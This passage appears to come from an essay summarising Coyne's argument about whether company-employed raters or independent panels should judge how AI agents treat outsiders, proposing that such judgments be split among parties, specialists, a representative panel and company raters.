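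One objection is that raters work for the company and answer to it. Coyne replies that institutions can give authority away, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. A panel could therefore have real authority, but an agency is independent only if the government can't ignore its decisions at will. A company that asked a panel about outsiders but kept the right to discard the answer would only be using the panel's members as evidence.

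Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into parts and choosing a suitable role for each. For the four deals, the two parties could report what each deal is worth to them, and specialists could estimate the outsider's loss. A representative panel could decide how to weigh these results, and the company's own raters could check for lies and breaches of its rules. The developer would also need to check each group's work differently. If it discarded the comparisons that most divided the panel, as NVIDIA does with its raters, it would lose the votes that show where people most disagree about whom an agent should protect.
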